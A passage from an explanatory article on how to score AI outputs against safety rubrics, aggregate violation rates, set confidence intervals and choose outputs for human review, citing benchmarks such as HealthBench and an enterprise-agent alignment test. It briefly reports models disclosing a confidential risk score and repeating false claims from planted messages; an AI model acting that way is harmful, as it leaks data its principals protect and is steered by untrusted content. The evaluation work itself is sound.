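The veto had a large effect on the published results. OpenAI's o3 averaged 61.4 on the strict score and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 38.5, a gap of almost 23 points. The study automatically rejected 41.4 percent of Claude's reports and 10 percent of o3's. If these are the reports that the veto set to 0, the rest averaged about 66 for Claude and 68 for o3, which nearly closes the gap. But Asthana and colleagues found that four other ways of weighting the two halves of the score changed each agent's mean by less than one point. When they discuss those weightings, they list the agents in the opposite order from the main results, so only the size of the change is usable.

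With a veto, a single false flag on a critical criterion gives a faultless output the maximum risk score. If the judge has a 2 percent false positive rate on each of two critical criteria, this happens to about 4 percent of faultless outputs. The more criteria count as critical, the more the veto behaves like an all-must-pass rule. The list of critical criteria should therefore be short, and the judge's false positive rate on each should be very low.

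The table compares the rules on A and B. The last column gives the smallest number of minor flags, out of a possible 27, that would score at least as high as A.

| Rule | A: one critical flag | B: three minor flags | Minor flags needed to match A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 0.034 | 0.103 | 1 |
| Weighted share (10 and 1) | 0.213 | 0.064 | 10 |
| Highest severity | 0.90 | 0.10 | Impossible |
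| Noisy-OR | 0.90 | 0.27 | 22 |
| Barach's rule | 0.90 | 0.19 | Impossible (27 flags give 0.76) |
| All-must-pass | Fail | Fail | 1 |
| Share flagged with veto | 1 | 0.103 | Impossible |

Scores in different rows are not comparable. The same answer scores 0.213 under the weighted share and 0.90 under noisy-OR, so a cut-off chosen for one rule is meaningless for another. None of the rules can correct for a violation the judge misses. If the judge overlooks the missing suicide warning, A scores 0 under all of them.

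### What to divide by

If a rule uses the share of criteria flagged, its designers must decide whether to count criteria that do not apply. Suppose an output has two flags and only 8 of the 29 criteria apply to it. Dividing by 29 gives 0.069, and dividing by 8 gives 0.25.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) splits 100 points equally among the criteria that apply within each dimension of quality. On most dimensions, an answer earns all of a criterion's points for meeting it, half for partly meeting it and none for an omission, and it loses half for an error. For example, one answer met one of the seven criteria that applied on a dimension, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 2.5 ÷ 7, or 35.71 out of 100. Penalising errors more heavily than omissions is sensible when a wrong statement could do more damage than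 a missing one.

The judge may also lack the information to assess a criterion that applies. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, has a separate "cannot assess" verdict and lets the user skip the criterion, score it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a failure. If the judge could not assess the other 21 criteria in the example above, skipping them would leave the risk score at 0.25, while counting them as failures would raise it to 23 ÷ 29, or 0.79. Skipping a critical criterion is dangerous because an output that the judge could not check looks the same as one that passed, so it is safer to send that output to a person.

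Dividing by the number of applicable criteria works for failure rates, as the earlier example of answers with links showed, but less well for deciding which output to read. An output with one minor flag out of two applicable criteria scores 0.5, while one with five flags out of 29 scores 0.17, even though the second probably has more wrong with it. Weights add another distortion. If the user never mentions anything dangerous, the two critical criteria may not apply to B. Its total weight then falls from 47 to 27, and the same three minor faults score 0.111 instead of 0.064.

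Highest severity, noisy-OR and Barach's rule do not divide by anything, so inapplicable criteria do not affect them. This is a good reason to prefer one of them for selecting outputs.

### Scores that reward good answers

Many published rubrics give points for good features as well as deducting them for bad ones. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, with criteria written by physicians and worth between −10 and +10 points each. A high score is good:

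HealthBench score = points from all the criteria that the answer meets ÷ total positive points available

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through an answer about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding would not stop. The answer earned 7 points for recommending fluids but missed 8 because it gave no specific dose of clotting factor. It also failed to tell the user to call for emergency help, which lost it 10 possible points and triggered a separate criterion worth −10. The total was −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

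An output's score can be negative because deductions count in the numerator but not in the denominator. Papers handle negative scores differently. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the official protocol as averaging the scores of all conversations and then clipping the mean, so that a negative mean becomes 0. *InclusionMed* and the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) follow the same order. So does *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions modelled on HealthBench. However, Ravichandran and colleagues publish pseudocode that clips each answer's score before averaging.

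The order of clipping and averaging can change which system scores higher. If a system scores 0.6 on one answer and −0.4 on another, averaging first gives 0.1, while clipping the −0.4 to 0 first gives 0.3. A second system that scores 0.2 on both answers averages 0.2 either way, so it beats the first system only if averaging comes first.

Clipping each answer's score can only raise the mean or leave it unchanged, because no answer can score above 1. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the medical assistant DR. INFO, compare its score of 0.68 on the hard part of HealthBench with a published 0.46 for GPT-5. If the 0.68 comes from their pseudocode and the 0.46 from the official protocol, clipping could explain some of the difference.

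When the aim is to find harmful answers, there is no reason to clip individual scores at zero, because clipping gives a harmful answer at −0.4 the same score as an unhelpful one at 0. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark on Saudi dialect and culture, keeps negative scores for this reason. An answer that is wrong and adds invented details misleads the user, which is worse than giving no help.

Points for good features also tend to favour long answers, which have more room to meet the criteria. HealthBench Professional, a later version of the benchmark, added a length correction. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* applies the correction to the hard part of HealthBench, where it works out at about 8 points out of 100 deducted for every 1,000 characters beyond roughly 2,000, with a similar bonus for shorter answers. The report's own medical model, KMed-31B, fell from 41.9 to 25.3, while GPT-5.6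 Sol, whose answers were less than half as long, rose from 38.6 to 41.2. This moved KMed-31B from first place to last among these two models and Claude Opus 5. Risk scores can have the opposite bias, because a short answer makes fewer statements that could be wrong.

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) avoids negative scores by giving an answer points for each bad feature it leaves out, as well as for each good feature it includes. It has 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, and each criterion is worth 1, 2, 3 or 5 points. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by all the points in the rubric, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

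One HelpBench question asks why a bridge, an unlisted entry point to the Tor anonymity network, hides the fact that someone is using Tor. The factual part of the rubric has three true statements worth 13 points in total and two false ones worth 8. The two scoring methods treat evasive and wrong answers differently:

| Answer | HealthBench's method | HelpBench's method |
|---|---|---|
| All three true statements, neither false one | 13 ÷ 13 = 1 | 21 ÷ 21 = 1 |
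| None of the five statements | 0 ÷ 13 = 0 | 8 ÷ 21 = 0.38 |
| Both false statements, no true ones | −8 ÷ 13 = −0.62 | 0 ÷ 21 = 0 |

HelpBench's method scores the evasive answer differently from the wrong one, whereas HealthBench's method would clip both to 0. But HelpBench's method also gives an answer with no relevant content 0.38 on the facts. The full score would be different because HelpBench adds criteria on tone and relevance to every question, but its average of 82 percent across 18 models still includes credit for errors that the models did not make.

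Both methods rank the answers to any single question in the same order, because they differ only in where the scale starts and how wide it is. Averages over many questions can differ, since some rubrics have far more negative points than others.

Another advantage of HelpBench's method is that it gives the same score whether a criterion describes a fault or its absence. Akyürek and colleagues note this about an equivalent formula in PRBench. In the haemophilia example, the method gives 7 ÷ 35, or 0.20, because the answer earned only the points for fluids. Rewording "fails to direct the user to emergency help" (−10) as "directs the user to emergency help" (+10) leaves this score at 0.20 but changes the HealthBench score from −0.12 to 0.20.

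A HelpBench score is one minus the weighted share. The haemophilia answer lost 28 of the 35 points, so its weighted share is 0.80 and its HelpBench score is 0.20. HelpBench scores therefore have the same weakness as the weighted share, in that enough small successes can make up for a serious failure.

### Equal weights or no offsetting

In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that adding up relevant factors with equal weights often predicts an outcome about as well as carefully chosen weights do. Equal weights are also easy to explain, and nobody can adjust them to favour a particular system.

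Equal weights are a good substitute for moderately different weights, but not for very different ones. Suppose the judge flags every criterion independently and equally often. The correlation between the equally weighted total and the weighted total is then the average weight divided by the square root of the average squared weight. If the weights are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the correlation is 0.90, so both totals put outputs in much the same order. With two weights of 10 and 27 weights of 1, it falls to 0.58.

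Tests on answers to typical questions agree with the first of these results. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of combining the same criteria and judge's marks into a total score. The total favoured the better of two answers 72.2 to 73.2 percent of the time with one judge, and 71.3 to 73.3 percent with another. The simplest method already used importance ratings from 1 to 5, so the experiment did not test equal weights, but it suggests that refining moderate weights brings little benefit.

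However, an average over all outputs can hide errors in ranking the worst ones. Suppose the judge flags each of the two critical criteria in 1 percent of outputs and each minor criterion in 10 percent. The correlation between the equally weighted and weighted totals rises to 0.80, but only because critical flags are now rare. Equal weights still rank an output like A below one like B. About 2 percent of outputs have a critical flag, and an evaluator most needs to rank these correctly.

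The argument against offsetting concerns harm rather than prediction. Good advice on sleep and meals doesn't make it safer to overlook a suicidal remark. Any weighted sum allows this kind of offsetting if the rubric is long enough. Under the haemophilia rubric, an answer that covers fluids and dosing but never mentions emergency help scores (7 + 8 − 10) ÷ 25, or 0.20. One that only tells the user to call for help scores 10 ÷ 25, or 0.40, so the two are ranked correctly. If the rubric gains five useful but less urgent criteria worth 5 points each, and only the longer answer meets them, that answer rises to 30 ÷ 50, or 0.60. The answer that could save the patient drops to 10 ÷ 50, or 0.20, even though the weight of the emergency criterion hasn't changed.

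A veto gives every output with a critical failure the same score, regardless of how serious the failure is or how good the rest of the output is. This makes it too coarse to measure gradual improvement. If a system halves its minor errors, the scores of outputs that still have a critical flag will not change.

Equal weights fit criteria of similar severity, especially when experts can't agree on finer differences or when the aim is to compare the general quality of systems. But if a violation would make a reasonable person reject the output whatever else it contained, good results on other criteria shouldn't offset it. A rubric like RubRIX contains both kinds of criteria, so a sound default is to give the critical ones a veto and weight the rest equally. Reporting critical flags and the share of minor criteria flagged in separate columns also lets readers see why an output scored high.

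A score's description can imply that all violations count equally when its formula weights them differently, so the formula has to be checked too. In the follow-up to RubRIX, Goel and colleagues describe their average over dimensions as the proportion of questions flagged, but an inattention flag raises that average 1.75 times as much as an inaccuracy flag.

### Where the weights come from

Most published weights come from expert judgement. For PRBench, finance and law professionals first placed each criterion in one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then chose a number within that level. Critical levels run from 8 to 10 points, positive or negative, and slight ones from 1 to 3. Akyürek and colleagues say that choosing the level first makes the weights more consistent. Annotators for the research-agent benchmark in *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues,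 2026) gave each criterion a weight between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. They also labelled criteria as "must have" or "nice to have", but the score uses only the weights, so a report can lack something essential and make up for it elsewhere.

To set the weights, experts can be asked how many answers with too little hedging would be as bad as one answer that overlooks a suicidal remark. If an expert says ten, the critical criterion should have ten times the weight. If the expert says that no number would be enough, the criterion needs a veto. This question is more concrete than asking for a number from 1 to 10, which has no clear meaning until someone puts it into a formula. Several experts should answer separately, and the evaluator can then recompute the scores with the lowest and highest weights they gave. If the same outputs rank highest each time, the disagreement doesn't matter much.

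The alternative is to fit the weights to confirmed harm. People read a sample of outputs and record whether each one could have hurt the user. A statistical model such as logistic regression estimates how much each flag raises the chance of harm. For noisy-OR, the evaluator can estimate a flag's *p* more directly, as the share of outputs with only that flag that reviewers found harmful. This estimate already accounts for false flags, since an output with a false flag and no other fault counts as harmless.

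Fitted weights work best for common failures, but critical failures are usually rare. If reviewers find harm in 9 of 10 outputs flagged for a missed suicide warning, the estimate for *p* is 0.9, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.98. If the sample contains no such outputs, the data give no basis for any weight, and setting it to zero would be badly wrong. Fitted weights for minor criteria will also be unreliable if reviewers read only outputs that scored high under the old weights, because few of those outputs will have only one minor flag.

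A practical approach is to start with expert weights and adjust the weights of common criteria once there are enough confirmed cases. The evaluator should test the adjusted weights on outputs that were not used to fit them. Critical criteria should keep their veto even if the sample contains no harm from them, because a few hundred outputs are too few to rule out harm from a rare, severe failure.

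## From scored outputs to a result for a system

Grading 1,000 outputs gives 1,000 risk scores. An evaluator has to reduce those scores to a few numbers to compare systems or decide whether one is fit for release. Each common summary measures something different.

| Summary | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mean risk score | How much of the rubric does the average output fail? |
| Violation rate | How often does an output contain at least one violation? |
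| Number of critical violations | How often does the system make a mistake that matters whatever else the output contains? |
| Violation rate per category | In which kinds of work do violations occur? |
| Worst result over repeated attempts | On how many tasks does the system fail at least once in several tries? |

### What a mean hides

Suppose two systems each produce 1,000 outputs, graded on 29 criteria. System X has one flag on each of 300 outputs, and System Y has six flags on each of 50 outputs. Both have 300 flags in total, so both have a mean risk score of 300 ÷ (1,000 × 29), or 0.0103. If the flags are correct, the violation rate is 30 percent for X and 5 percent for Y.

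People who use X will see a violation six times as often as people who use Y, but Y's bad outputs are probably much worse. The violation rate doesn't show the difference in severity. If Y's developers cut the flags on each bad output from six to two, Y's violation rate would still be 5 percent. Reporting the average number of flags per violating output (one for X, six for Y) alongside the violation rate shows both differences.

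Means are especially hard to interpret when the score includes a veto. If 2 percent of outputs have a critical flag and therefore score 1, they add 0.02 to the mean, about twice as much as all 300 of X's minor flags. Critical violations therefore need their own count. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, gives one, reporting that human raters found 13 failures of its minimum safety standard in 360 cases, or 3.6 percent.

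The way scores are combined can change the result for a system. LatticeFlow's *Risk Policies* describes a commercial tool in which users combine risk scores from several evaluations by taking the mean, maximum or minimum. The tool then assigns a risk level to the combined score. Scores of 1, 1 and 9.5 out of 10 would be rated "medium" using the mean, "critical" using the maximum and "low" using the minimum.

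### How a small rate grows with use

The chance of at least one violation grows with the number of outputs, just as the chance of at least one false flag grows with the length of a rubric. If each output independently has the same chance *p* of containing a violation, the chance of at least one violation in *n* outputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At 2 percent per output, the chance is 18 percent for 10 outputs, 64 percent for 50 and 98 percent for 200.

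In practice, some prompts are much riskier than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each prompt its own probability of causing a failure, and multiplies the chances that each one causes no failure to get the chance that none does. How the risk is spread across prompts matters most when people repeat a request. Suppose one system fails 2 percent of the time on every prompt, while another always fails on 2 percent of prompts and never on the rest. Over 50 different prompts chosen at random, both have a 64 percent chance of at least one violation. If someone picks one prompt at random and sends it 50 times, the chance is still 64 percent for the first system but only 2 percent for the second.

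Jones and colleagues also forecast how bad the riskiest prompt will be in a much larger set, by extrapolating from the ten riskiest prompts in a test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risks over 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn of a problem, but when the forecast is 1 percent, the true value could be 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

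Running each task several times shows which failures are occasional. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks in simulated business software. In one task, the agent had to answer a customer's question without disclosing a confidential risk score. Twelve models disclosed it in at least one run, but only seven did so in all three. The other five could have looked either safe or unsafe in a single run.

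A simple summary of repeated runs is the share of tasks with at least one violation in *k* attempts. Capability evaluations often report the share of tasks that a system passes at least once in *k* attempts. More attempts raise both shares, making a system look more capable but less safe, so results are comparable only for the same *k*. *Claw-Eval* (2026) defines both the share of tasks passed at least once and the share passed every time. The share passed every time is the one to use for risk.

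If there are more than *k* runs of a task, the evaluator can use all of them. With *N* runs, of which *c* contain a violation:

chance of at least one violation in *k* attempts = 1 − (ways to choose *k* runs from the *N* − *c* clean ones) ÷ (ways to choose *k* runs from all *N*)

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives this formula for successes, and it also works for violations. Suppose 2 of 10 runs contain a violation and *k* is 3. Of the 120 ways to choose three runs, 56 include no violation, so the estimated chance of at least one violation in three runs is 53 percent. Putting the observed rate of 20 percent into the earlier formula gives 49 percent, and this shortcut underestimates the chance on average.

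Studies disagree about how many attempts are enough. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single attempt misclassifies 7.6 percent of prompts, and recommends at least three. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) used 100 attempts and concluded that three or fewer cannot establish how reliable a system is under repeated use. The number needed depends on how rare a failure the evaluator wants to find. If a prompt fails half the time, three attempts will catch it in seven cases out of eight. A prompt that fails 2 percent of the time will pass all three attempts 94 percent of the time, and all 100 attempts 13 percent of the time.

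### Which prompts the result describes

An overall rate gives each category of work the weight it happens to have in the test. In Sadon and colleagues' results, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a violation rate of 22 percent, counting each run once however many violations it contains. But they fail at different work:

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds and order support | 0 of 18 runs | 12 of 18 runs |
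| Confidential fields and planted documents | 12 of 36 runs | 3 of 36 runs |

To estimate the rate for a particular use, an evaluator can reweight the categories:

rate in use = sum over categories of (share of real use × violation rate in that category)

If a company's work were split evenly between these two categories, the formula would give 17 percent for Astra and 38 percent for Opus. If only a fifth of the work were refunds, it would give 27 percent for Astra and 20 percent for Opus, reversing their order. These figures are based on 6 tasks in one category and 12 in the other, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than for predicting either model's behaviour.

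The same calculation applies to prompts the evaluator chose because they are hard. Suppose a test has 500 hard prompts with a violation rate of 20 percent and 500 ordinary ones with a rate of 1 percent. The overall rate on the test is 10.5 percent, but if hard prompts make up only 2 percent of real use, the rate in use is about 1.4 percent. Hard prompts are still worth including because they produce more violations to study, but their results belong in a separate column. Choosing prompts because one of the compared systems failed on them puts that system at a disadvantage, so the evaluator should avoid it.

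If a test has only hard prompts, no reweighting can recover the violation rate in ordinary use. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. Kaur notes that even a perfect result on such prompts puts no limit on the violation rate in ordinary use unless there is evidence linking test results to ordinary use. The test prompts may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

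Weighting also matters when tasks have different numbers of criteria. Suppose one output fails 5 of 10 criteria and another fails 5 of 40. Averaging the two failure rates gives 0.31, but pooling all 50 criteria gives 0.20, because the longer rubric counts for more. Wang and colleagues score each task separately and then average the scores, so every task has equal weight. This is the better default, since rubric length is a poor measure of a task's importance.

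### How much chance affects the result

A different set of tasks would give a somewhat different violation rate. A 95 percent interval expresses this uncertainty, but the usual formula assumes that outputs are independent, and repeated runs of one task are not. In one of Sadon and colleagues' tasks, Slack messages contained a false claim that someone had reopened a support ticket. Sixteen models repeated the claim in 47 of their 48 runs. Fifteen of them made the same mistake in all three runs, so the second and third runs added almost no information.

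The remedy is to resample whole tasks, a form of bootstrap. For a test with 41 tasks, a program draws 41 at random, allowing repeats, then keeps all the runs for each task drawn and computes the violation rate. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the rates form the interval.

Sadon and colleagues also use a bootstrap, and report an interval of 15 to 29 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Treating all 123 of its runs as independent gives the same interval, but these are three runs of each of 41 tasks. If the three runs of each task always agreed, there would be only 41 independent observations, and the interval would be about 9 to 35 percent. The right interval for other tasks of this kind is probably between these two.

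A narrower interval would be right for a claim about these 41 tasks alone, because the choice of tasks would no longer add uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two measures of accuracy. As Executive Gov, a news site, explains, "benchmark accuracy" concerns a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" concerns a broader population of similar ones. Evaluators usually want to know generalized accuracy.

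When tasks share a source, a system's score is less certain than the number of tasks suggests. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small model on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from 10 templates. In the 10-template case, 95 percent intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51 percent of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85 percent. This method works poorly with very few sources because they provide too little variation to resample.

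Adding tasks therefore usually helps more than adding runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which answering every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, but adding questions can keep reducing it.

To compare two systems, the evaluator should give both the same tasks and analyse the difference on each one. Suppose two systems each attempt the same 200 tasks once. The first has violations on 30 tasks and the second on 18, a difference of 6 percentage points. Treating the results as separate samples gives an interval from −0.3 to 12.3 points, so the systems might be equally safe. But suppose 14 of the tasks produced violations from both systems, leaving 16 with violations from only the first and 4 from only the second. A paired analysis uses this overlap and narrows the interval to between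 1.7 and 10.3 points, which makes equal safety implausible. Miller recommends paired comparisons because the same questions tend to be hard for different systems.

Comparing many systems can also produce false differences. Nineteen systems form 171 pairs, and if all were equally safe, testing each pair at the usual 5 percent level would still show eight or nine differences by chance, on average. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for the number of comparisons and can resample whole groups of related outputs.

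Differences in critical violations are the hardest to establish because the counts are small. In one comparison in *PresenceBench*, 6 of 72 cases failed the safety standard under one condition and 1 of 72 under the other. The interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, so the result justifies collecting more data but not declaring one condition safer.

### When there are no violations

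When a test finds no violations, the usual formula for a confidence interval gives a range from 0 to 0, as though the system could never fail. The bootstrap gives the same range, because resampling clean outputs produces only clean outputs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for small tests, such as the Wilson interval, which keeps a sensible width at 0 percent. The usual formula can also fail in larger tests when violations are rare. With 2 critical violations in 1,000 outputs, it gives a lower limit below zero.

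For zero violations in *n* independent outputs, there is a simple upper bound. The evaluator finds the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Zero violations in 300 outputs is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 percent, or 100 violations in every 10,000 outputs. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an upper bound of 13.9 percent for a result of this kind with only 20 outputs. Kaur calculates that 520 clean outputs lower the bound to 0.57 percent, and that getting it below 0.1 percent takes nearly 3,000. If the 300 outputs came from three runs of each of 100 tasks, and runs of the same task always agreed, the bound would be about 3 percent instead of 1.

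### What to report together

A system can have a low violation rate because it does very little. In Sadon and colleagues' test, Amazon's Nova Pro had a violation rate of 23 percent, close to the lowest, but did the task correctly in only 30 of its 122 answered runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 88 of 123. A report should therefore include a measure of task success alongside the violations.

The table gives a suggested set of numbers for an invented system that attempted 200 tasks three times each.

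| Number to report | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, with an interval from resampling whole tasks | 48 of 600 outputs, or 8% (5–11%) | Gives the frequency of failure and its uncertainty |
| Tasks with at least one violation in three runs | 24 of 200, or 12% | Separates repeated failures on a few tasks from occasional failures on many |
| Critical violations, with an upper bound | 0 of 600, but the true rate could be 1.5% | Keeps rare, serious failures from disappearing into an average |
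| Violation rate per category | Medication: 30 of 150; everything else: 18 of 450 | Lets readers reweight the result for their own use |
| Average flags per violating output | 1.4 | Distinguishes isolated faults from outputs that fail in many ways |
| Outputs that did the task correctly | 510 of 600, or 85% | Exposes a system that avoids violations by doing little |

The bound on critical violations is conservative because it counts the 200 tasks, not the 600 outputs, as independent. The evaluator should also report how they chose the prompts and how many outputs had no usable answer. The mean risk score is most useful for comparing versions of one system on the same prompts and rubric, where it can show a drop in the number of flags before the violation rate changes.

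## Setting the threshold for human review

Reviewers can rarely read every output in a large batch, so the evaluator needs a rule for choosing which ones they read. The simplest rule is a review threshold, which sends a person every output whose risk score reaches a set value. A threshold alone misses several kinds of output that someone should read, so a sound design also sends an output to review if it is flagged on a critical criterion, if two judges disagree about it, or if it is randomly selected.

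### Four triggers on one batch

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 outputs on 29 criteria and flags 600 outputs. Each output's risk score is the share of criteria flagged. Suppose also that reviewers eventually read all 600, so we know what they would have found under each rule.

| Flags on the output | Risk score | Outputs | Outputs with a confirmed violation | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
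| None | 0 | 9,400 | Not read | Unknown |
| One | 0.034 | 450 | 290 | 64% |
| Two | 0.069 | 100 | 84 | 84% |
| Three or more | 0.103 or higher | 50 | 46 | 92% |

A threshold of 0.05 sends the 150 outputs with two or more flags to review. Reviewers would find violations in 130 of them, so they would waste little time. But they would never see the other 290 of the 420 violating outputs, which have only one flag each.

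Thirty outputs have a flag on a critical criterion, such as overlooking a remark about suicide, and for 24 of them it is the only flag. These 24 score 0.034, which is below the threshold, so they would not be reviewed. Sending every output with a critical flag to review raises the number of outputs to review from 150 to 174. Building a veto into the score would have the same effect, but a separate trigger works with any scoring formula and records why each output was selected.

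Neither trigger helps if the judge raises no flag. One remedy is to have a second judge answer only the critical criteria. A person should then decide any case that the second judge flags but the first passed. Limiting the second judge to critical criteria keeps the number of human reviews down, since two judges would often disagree about matters like hedging.

Two judges can also miss the same violation, and then only a random sample can bring the output to a reviewer. The sample also lets evaluators estimate how many violations the judge misses. It should include outputs with a single minor flag, because evaluators who never read them cannot know that 64 percent of one-flag outputs contain a violation.

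| Trigger | Outputs it adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score of 0.05 or more | 150 | 150 |
| Any flag on a critical criterion | 24 | 174 |
| Second judge flags a critical criterion on an output the first judge passed | 20 | 194 |
| Random draw: 80 outputs with no flag, 20 with one minor flag | 100 | 294 |

Together the triggers select about 3 percent of the batch.

### A precedent from hospitals

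British hospitals use both a total score and the scores on single measurements to decide which patients need a doctor urgently. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) gives each of six measurements, such as pulse and breathing rate, between 0 and 3 points, and adds 2 points if the patient is on extra oxygen. A total of 5 or more triggers an urgent review, and 7 or more triggers an emergency one. A score of 3 on any single measurement also triggers a review, whatever the total.

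The first version of the score, from 2012, treated a 3 on any single measurement as seriously as a total of 5. Its designers chose this rule by consensus because they worried that staff might ignore one extreme value when everything else looked normal. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues later calculated the rule's effect on workload and detection in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores*, using 942,887 sets of measurements from one English hospital trust. Each day, acting on totals alone would have produced 220 calls to a doctor and detected 2.99 adverse outcomes (deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions to intensive care). Adding the single-item trigger raised the calls to 307 and the detected outcomes to 3.08.

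The extra trigger increased the workload by 40 percent and detection by 3 percent. Totals alone produced about 74 calls for each outcome detected, and the trigger added nearly a thousand calls for each additional outcome. The Royal College of Physicians kept the trigger but lowered the response to it. Since 2017, a single score of 3 has called for a prompt check, usually by a ward doctor, who decides whether to escalate.

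A design with single-item triggers and no total would also fail. The Royal College of Physicians notes that a patient can reach a total of 12, which indicates a very high risk, without scoring 3 on any item.

The hospital numbers do not carry over to AI outputs. In the hospital data, total scores alone caught 93.6 percent of adverse outcomes, partly because nurses measured each patient about 20 times per stay, so a patient who scored low in the morning could still trigger a call in the evening. A judge usually grades an AI output only once. In the invented batch, the score threshold sends only 6 of the 30 outputs with critical flags to review, and reviewing the other 24 as well adds only 16 percent to the review load.

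But Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the hospital score gives 3 points too readily, for values that do not signal imminent danger on their own. They suggested reserving the single-item trigger for more extreme values. An evaluator who marks ten of 29 criteria as critical would have the same problem. A critical flag can also lead to a quick check of the quoted words before anyone does a full review.

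### When judges disagree

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used disagreement to decide which of a benchmark's reference answers physicians should review. The benchmark, MedCalc-Bench, tests how well models calculate medical scores from patient notes. GPT-4, an older model, had helped produce the reference answers, and some were wrong. Physicians did not have time to recheck all 1,047 answers in the test set.

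In the first stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each reference answer five times, with access to web search. An answer counted as a likely error only if at least four of the five reviews found a clinically significant mistake. This flagged 279 of the 1,047 answers, or 26.6 percent, for further checking. A physician looked at seven of the flagged answers and agreed that all were wrong.

In the second stage, the same model recalculated every answer five times without seeing the original. At least four runs had to agree, with some allowance for near matches, and this produced a new answer for 887 questions. The researchers then chose 50 cases from those where the new and original answers differed most, and physicians solved them independently. The physicians agreed with the original answer in 10 cases and with the new one in 37.

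Physicians checked 50 of the original answers and found 40 wrong, so disagreement was an efficient way to find errors. The new answers were also wrong in 13 of these cases, so a person still had to decide between the two. The 80 percent error rate applies only to these 50 cases, which Ye and colleagues selected for their large disagreements.

The audit has two weaknesses as a template for triggering human review. All the runs used the same model, so if it misunderstood a scoring rule, it could make the same mistake in all five runs, and the vote would not catch it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this. They also set aside the 160 questions on which the runs could not agree, although they suspect that errors are more common there and a human reviewer would have been most useful on them.

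Requiring at least four of five reviews to report an error makes sense before claiming that an answer is wrong, because that claim needs strong evidence. The rule is too strict for deciding what a person should read. If each review of a borderline case is equally likely to go either way, at least four of five will report an error only 19 percent of the time. The five reviews will disagree 94 percent of the time, so sending every split vote to a person would catch most of these cases.

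*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes this kind of trigger for safety-critical work, with humans reviewing critical judgements when agreement between automated evaluators is low. Its example is a pre-surgery risk assessment. A patient who once received the cancer drug bleomycin can suffer fatal lung damage from the high oxygen levels used in routine anaesthesia, and the line recording that treatment may be buried deep in the patient's record. If an AI summary leaves it out, two judges that see only the summary will agree that nothing is wrong. Clegg and colleagues note that reading the source material by hand is still the only way to check for omissions, which is another reason to keep a random draw.

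### What a missed violation costs

Nothing so far justifies a threshold of 0.05. Many published cut-offs have no stated derivation either. LatticeFlow's tool sets the boundaries between its risk levels at 2, 4 and 9 on a ten-point scale, with no stated reason. In its introductory example, the score is 7 times the share of tests failed, so even a system that failed every test would score 7, below the "critical" level. Barach gives no derivation for the cut-offs of 0.30 for a suspicious document and 0.70 for a malicious one. Such numbers may work well, but a user can't tell how many violations they let through or how much reviewing they save.

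A team can instead derive a threshold from costs. Let *p* be the chance that an output contains a violation, *C* the cost of reviewing the output, *L* the loss from letting a violation through, and *d* the share of violations that a reviewer detects, which is below 1 because reviewers miss some.

expected cost without review = *p* × *L*

expected cost with review = *C* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

Review is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

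review if *p* > *C* ÷ (*L* × *d*)

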